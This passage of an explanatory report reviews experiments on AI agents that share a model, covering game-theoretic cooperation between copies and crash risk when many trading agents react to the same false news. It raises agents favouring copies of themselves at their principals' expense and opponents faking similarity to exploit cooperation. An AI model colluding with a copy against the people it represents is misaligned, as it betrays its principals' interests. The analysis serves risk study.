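The researchers then used four of the tests to calculate real similarity scores for pairs of models, using two methods. The first measured how often the two models gave the same answers. In the second, one model saw the other's answers and reasoning and judged how similar the two models were. The judging model didn't see its own answers and didn't know how the researchers would use its judgement.

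Nearly all the similarity scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was measured agreement on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, which was lower because the models often gave different answers. In the game, mutual defection earns each player 1 point and mutual cooperation earns each 2. When the models saw these low scores before playing each other, they almost always defected and earned 1.02 points on average. When they judged their similarity on the same exam themselves, the scores were much higher and they earned 1.62 points.

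This extra cooperation benefited the players, but a dishonest opponent might exploit it. The self-judged scores depended mostly on which model was judging, and they fell when the judge saw only the answers, without the reasoning. An opponent might therefore seem similar just by explaining itself in a familiar way, without faking a score.

With scores based on agreement about personality or moral questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from mutual cooperation. That is slightly more than Tewolde and colleagues found when players could delegate their choice to a mediator, and less than they found with enforceable contracts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

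### Telling models that they face a copy

In a real market, an agent is more likely to learn that its opponent runs on the same model than to be given a percentage for how similar they are. Sinishaw and colleagues told 13 models only that their opponents ran on the same model, in about 53,000 one-off games. In the two-player games, two copies of a model each saw the payoffs and tried to maximise their own reward without communicating. The researchers also rotated the action labels so that two copies that always picked the first option wouldn't seem to be coordinating.

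They scored each game by the two players' combined payoff, *a*. Let *N* be the combined payoff in the worst equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, *O* the best possible combined payoff, and *W* the worst possible. The score is:

(*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*

(*a* − *N*) / (*N* − *W*) if *a* is lower

A score of 0 therefore matches that equilibrium, 1 is the best possible result, and −1 is the worst.

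The two leading commercial models did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash got a perfect score in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The other 11 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, did best in games where both players benefited from making the same choice. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, for example, scored 0.7–0.9 in these games.

Several of these small models failed when the players had to choose differently, as two buyers' agents must if they want different bicycles. Three Gemma models scored below −0.5. Copies choosing at random would have scored about 0, so sharing a model made them do worse than chance. Model size didn't predict which of the small models would fail.

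Haggling resembles both kinds of game, because a buyer and a seller both want to agree on a price but each prefers a different one. The closest game in the study is the "battle of the sexes", in which both players want to match but disagree about which option is better. GPT-5.6 Luna did only moderately well at it, and Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, meaning its two copies almost always failed to match.

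Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the small models in games with four to six players divided into two teams. With three actions to choose from, nearly all of the models did worse than the equilibrium in almost every type of game. The researchers left out the two commercial models because they were too expensive to run.

### Why the two studies differ on the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of Sinishaw and colleagues' models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. These scores are weak evidence that knowing about the copy made a difference, even though they look like partial cooperation. With the two shops' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *N* is 2 and *O* is 6, so two agents that each tossed a coin would average a combined payoff of 4.5 and score 0.625. If one agent cooperated and the other defected, they would score 0.75, although the cooperator would get nothing. The study used different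 payoffs, but the same problem applies.

A comparison group given no information about the other player would have helped, but the researchers don't report one. GPT-4o's near-random play in the other study shows that a model can cooperate often without responding much to similarity.

The biggest disagreement is between OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, even at a similarity of 100%, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60, so it must have cooperated at least sometimes. The newer model may reason differently about copies. The prompts also differed. Kundu and colleagues reminded each agent that the two were independently maximising their own points, which might encourage defection. Sinishaw and colleagues also averaged over games with two to ten actions. Separating these explanations would require testing both models with the same prompt and payoffs.

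Six models fully cooperated when told that their opponent was 100% similar to them in how it reaches conclusions, while most of the small models didn't when they learned that they faced a copy. Being 100% similar in this way is a stronger claim than being "the same model".

### Shared identity or shared reasoning?

Long and Teplica compared two descriptions of the opponent in a 20-round game. Each player received 10 points per round and could put some of them into a shared pool, which grew by 60% before the players divided it equally. Some prompts said that the opponent was "another AI agent", and others said that it was the model itself. The second description was false in the two-player games, where GPT-4o, for example, played against Claude Sonnet 4.

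The effect depended on the goal in the prompt. When both players were told to prioritise their own payoff, GPT-4o contributed about 3 points more per round if it was also told it was facing itself. When both were told to prioritise the common good, it contributed 2.3 points less. The researchers then reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning, and stopped reminding the models in every round who their opponent was. The differences for GPT-4o shrank to 0.1 points more under the own-payoff goal and 0.5 points less under the common-good goal.

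When four real copies played together, some effects reversed. When pursuing the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew about the copies, whereas it had contributed less in the two-player version. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and 5 of the 12 comparisons in the four-player games weren't statistically significant. Still, simple loyalty to copies doesn't easily explain the results.

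In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. They varied whether an agent could expect the other player to reach the same conclusion, separately from whether that player was a copy of the agent. Agents cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so the apparent self-recognition was a response to the expected correlation.

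Meulemans and colleagues found that agents can infer whether an opponent resembles them, and that agents which plan ahead consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. These results suggest that hiding the names of the models wouldn't be enough to stop rival sellers' agents from cooperating. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents in the experiments saw either the full history of their interactions or how each of them had played against the same third parties. In the second case, the agents had no favours to return to each other, although they could still have rewarded a good reputation.

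A principal who wants to know how a particular model will behave may have to test it. Za and colleagues found that different companies' models behaved very differently, and some responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. With results from 5–10 scenarios, their method could explain an average of 51% of the variation in a model's behaviour in new scenarios, which is useful as a warning sign but leaves almost half unexplained.

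### What this implies for negotiation

None of these studies tests whether negotiators that know they share a model favour each other at their principals' expense. Long and Teplica recommend experiments in which agents can talk to each other, and Kundu and colleagues recommend games with several stages or a realistic context.

The reasoning that leads models to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma wouldn't lead a seller's agent to give a discount to a buyer's agent that is a copy of it. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so both gain if both cooperate. But a $5 discount on the bicycle costs the seller as much as the buyer gains. If the seller's agent asks for $5 less and the buyer's agent offers $5 more, the midpoint stays the same. Superrational agents still have a reason to avoid deadlock, and the results from Chicken suggest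 that a similarity score could encourage them to do so. The effect might be much larger or smaller in a real negotiation, where deadlock is rarely as bad as a crash.

A principal in a strong position could still get a worse deal if its agent proposed an even split because it was facing a copy of itself. In the earlier bicycle example, Rubinstein's formula gave a price of $88.57 when the seller was more patient and made the first offer. With an even split, the seller would get $80, or $8.57 less. But agents that share a model don't always split evenly, as the self-play results from the supply game showed.

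The evidence is more direct for rival sellers, because the game with prices from $2 to $5 is a small version of their problem. But the game had only one round and four prices, and the agents received a similarity score that real competitors wouldn't normally see.

A direct test of negotiators could have the same two agents haggle over the same item many times. In some runs each agent is told that the other runs on the same model, in some that it runs on a different one, and in others nothing about the other's model. Some of these statements would have to be false, so that researchers could separate the effect of believing in a shared model from the effect of sharing one. The test should also include cases where one side is more patient or has a better alternative, because an even split between sides in equal positions could come from either good bargaining or favouritism.

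## What happens when many traders in one market use the same model?

Traders that use the same model tend to make the same judgments. This keeps an asset's price close to its value when the judgments are correct, but adding more of these traders doesn't correct a shared mistake. In one simulation, a few hundred agents reacting to the same false report were enough to cause a crash. Other experiments have found that language models copy other traders less than people do, but agents can make the same mistake without copying anyone.

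### Why traders who think alike should rarely trade

Every trade has two sides, so a trader with a promising tip should ask why someone else is willing to bet against it. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information trade and common knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions, private information alone can never lead to a trade. Their theorem requires that:

- The traders dislike risk.
- They have already made every trade that would benefit both sides before any private information arrives, so nobody still needs to raise cash or insure against a loss.
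- They agree on how to interpret any piece of evidence. Traders with the same prior beliefs always do.
- It is *common knowledge* that both sides find the trade acceptable. Each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet, which could be about a share price. Trader A is thinking of betting trader B $1 that a share will rise. The evidence about the company fits one of five cases, and both traders know these odds:

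| Case | Chance of this case | Chance that the share rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

With its research, A can't tell case 1 from case 2, or case 3 from case 4. With its own, B can't tell case 2 from case 3, or case 4 from case 5. In case 3, A therefore thinks the share has a two-in-three chance of rising, while B thinks it has a two-in-three chance of falling, so they bet if neither thinks any further.

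But B would recognise case 1 and refuse, because the share will probably rise. So if A has narrowed the evidence down to cases 1 and 2 and B accepts, it must be case 2, and A will probably lose. A should therefore refuse in both cases, and would obviously refuse in case 5. By the same reasoning, B should refuse in cases 4 and 5. Both would accept only in case 3, where each has an even chance of winning, and a trader who dislikes risk should refuse that bet too.

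In Milgrom and Stokey's model, prices still move to reflect private information under these conditions, but nobody can profit by trading on it.

A shared model helps to meet only some of the conditions. Two agents with the same model will probably interpret a company's accounts similarly, unless their instructions differ. But one principal may need cash while another has too much money in one company, which gives both a good reason to trade. The agents may also fail to ask what the other side's willingness to trade reveals. How well AI agents can do this is a critical open question, according to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026). If they can't, two copies of one model with different information will bet against each other in case 3.

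### Errors that don't cancel out

If traders' errors are independent, some traders overestimate a share's value and others underestimate it, so their average is more accurate than a typical trader. Correlated errors cancel out less. Suppose *n* traders have errors of the same typical size, and *r* is the correlation between any two traders' errors. The variance of their average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of one trader's error. For independent traders it would be 1/*n* times. The group is therefore only as accurate as this many independent traders:

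*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If each trader's estimate is typically off by $10, the average of 100 independent estimates is typically off by $1. If the traders' errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.7 with each other, the average is typically off by $8.38. However many traders join, their average is never more accurate than that of 1/*r* independent traders, or about 1.4 in this case.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reported that ten agents using the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated prediction market, the correlation between copies of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.696, which makes ten copies equivalent to 1.38 independent forecasters. The average correlation for four small models, each used on its own, was 0.679, equivalent to 1.42 forecasters.

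The agents in this market bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent. That gap is within the margin of error, but the extra agents clearly didn't help, and increasing their number from 5 to 40 made no real difference. For pairs of different models, the correlation was about 0.40, which would make ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

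These correlations are probably higher than in a real market. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, and the agents were given only the question and the current price. Traders with different data should make more varied mistakes.

Some of the correlation comes from training that also makes models more accurate. When developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, the correlation between its copies' errors rose from 0.47 to 0.75, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. A principal choosing a model for one agent would want the more accurate version, even if the market would benefit from more variety.

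Traders who use models from different companies may still get similar advice. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three gave a buy or sell recommendation on the same stock, all three recommended buying at least 95% of the time, even after the market had fallen. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so the three models together were equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers.

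That number comes from live recommendations, not a simulation. But it overstates how much the models agreed, because it excludes every case where at least one model recommended holding or gave no recommendation. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's recommendations were to sell, so most of those must have been among the excluded cases.

### Better prices, unless everyone reads the same false story

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's value. The rest of two models' orders was more alike when both models were more capable, but whether they came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging these models, no matter how many, would still leave about half of a single model's variance, roughly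 the same as averaging two independent traders. The link to capability is tentative because the study included only seven models.

The researchers then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later dropped to $90. The language-model agents saw a rough estimate of this value, along with recent prices and their own holdings. The other traders bought and sold at random. The price rose when traders wanted to buy more than they wanted to sell, and fell when they wanted to sell more.

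As language models replaced the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. With no random traders left, the average gap between the two was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but it placed the smallest orders for a given gap and so corrected the price more slowly. These results don't show that the agents could value a company, since they received an estimate of the true value.

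In another version, every agent also read eight market comments each round. When the comments mixed ordinary good and bad news, every order pushed the price towards the true value. When all eight said the estimate was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction. With no random traders left, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone. Random traders' mistakes mostly cancel out, whereas the agents were all selling for the same reason.

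The evidence that better models make markets riskier is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Sonnet placed the most orders in the wrong direction, but the misleading comments increased volatility less with Sonnet than with the other two models. The market also had no traders who knew the true value and could profit by buying when the price was too low.

### How many agents does it take to crash a market?

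In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) included traders who buy whenever the price is too low, and measured how many agents it takes to overwhelm them. They first asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash what to do with 300 shares after an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

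The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, using agents that bought and sold with the probabilities they had measured. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. With DeepSeek's probabilities, the false report caused a crash, meaning a fall of at least 5%, in this share of runs:

| Agents | Runs that crashed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

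The speed of selling matters more than the amount. Bargain hunters buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should therefore lower the price by about $2.50, and in the simulation it fell by 2.6%. Two hundred agents own only 60,000 shares, but they sell them within four minutes, in blocks of 300. Each sale also moves the price further once the market becomes volatile, as happened in the American "flash crash" of 2010. When the researchers removed this effect, or had each agent split its sale into four, 200 agents never caused a crash.

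Mixing the three models didn't help. All of them sell in response to the report, so 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs. Giving the agents different investment styles reduced this to 4%, and having them decide at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, reduced it to zero. But the crashes returned with more agents, in every run with 400 agents using different styles and in 97% of runs with 600 agents deciding at different intervals.

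Agents can also worsen a crash they didn't start. One large sale lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which often sold when the price had dropped and they were losing money. With Gemini agents, which sometimes bought when the price dropped, the fall was 10.8%. Luna agents ignored price changes, so they added nothing to the fall.

Wang and Saxena tested several controls. This table shows the average fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents:

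| | False report | Moderate selling by others | Heavy selling by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pauses trading | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents need a second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents' orders freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

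The exchange pauses trading under the rule for large American stocks, which depends on how far the price is from its average over the previous five minutes. The false report never triggered a pause because the agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the average falls along with the price. Requiring a second source works only if that source is reliable. When the check failed for half of the agents, 88% of runs crashed.

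The order freeze was the most effective single control across the three situations. Like the price limits for negotiating agents, it runs in ordinary software, so it doesn't wait for the model or rely on its judgement. It does cause some false alarms, on average 0.6 in a calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 with 400 Gemini agents.

The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what it makes an agent do. The limit in the table stops an agent from trading. When the researchers instead had agents sell automatically after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks led to a fall of more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents over the limit.

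### Do language models follow the crowd?

The agents in that simulation sold because they had all read the same report or seen the same fall in price, and none deliberately copied the others. Economists use *herding* more narrowly, for traders who disregard their own information and follow what others have done.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, used four AI models to repeat a herding experiment that earlier researchers had run with 32 financial professionals. In the simplest version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The models followed their private signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals did so in 46–51%.

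The difference in herding itself was smaller. The professionals followed the crowd regardless of their signal in only 5–6% of decisions, and the models never did, according to the fuller results in Hansen and Lee's 2026 presentation of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

The models avoided herding partly because they mistakenly ignored what earlier trades revealed. In one instance, four traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only its own signal, and valued the asset at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. Taking the earlier trades into account, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. Traders who accept the bet in case 3 make a similar mistake by ignoring what the other side's behaviour reveals.

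A firm would have good reason to correct this, because when Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models' average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. With that guidance, the models herded in 47% of decisions. Low herding rates in models without such guidance are therefore weak evidence about agents that firms have tuned for trading. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

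Each trader in the Federal Reserve experiment had a private signal, so the results provide little evidence about agents that all read the same news. Hansen and Lee leave the effects of many traders using the same model to future research.

### When does agreement steady a market?

Agents that buy when an asset is cheap and sell when it is expensive push its price back towards its value, while agents that sell because the price is falling push it further down. When agents share a model, they act together, which strengthens either effect. Even agents of the first kind do harm if they share a wrong estimate of the asset's value, as the misleading comments showed.

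The effect also depends on whom the agents replace, because people's errors are correlated too. Suppose 100 people are each typically off by $10, with a correlation of 0.4, so their average is typically off by $6.37. Replacing them with 100 agents that are each typically off by $5, with a correlation of 0.7, would reduce the average's error to $4.19. The price would usually be more accurate even though the agents shared more of their mistakes. A crash could still become more likely, because that depends on how many agents sell at once and who is there to buy.

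Studies of bubbles have reached different conclusions about how agents behave. As Hansen and Lee recount, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that agents kept prices near fundamental value, but those agents had full information about dividends and interest rates, which made the value easy to calculate. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found human-like biases that together produced familiar market patterns. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found a wide range of behaviour across 15 models. Some markets with mixed models swung widely without any outside shock, so mixing models doesn't always make a market calmer.

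### What simulations leave out

Real traders would adapt to the agents. Some might learn to buy when agents oversell, which would make crashes shallower. Others might bet that prices will fall and then publish a false report to drive them down. The simulated traders in both studies followed fixed rules or fixed prompts, so neither study shows which effect would be stronger.

Tests on past events can also mislead because models may remember the events. Wang and Saxena showed the models a false report that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the report named Barack Obama, and in 96% when it said "the President" instead. Many of its replies to the original version identified the hack or called the report a hoax. An attacker would write a new report, which no model could remember.

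A model's memory of its training data can inflate trading profits in the same way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents' returns relative to risk fell by 51–62% once the test period moved past the end of the models' training data. Reports on trading systems also often omit transaction costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found them reported for only 47 of the 80 systems it reviewed.

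The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on the market's depth, and grows roughly in proportion to it. The figure of 200 to 300 is for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the American broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but to cause a crash, those agents would all have to own the same stock, react to the same report in the same way and sell within minutes of each other. Nobody seems to have published how many agents trade any particular stock, or which models they use.
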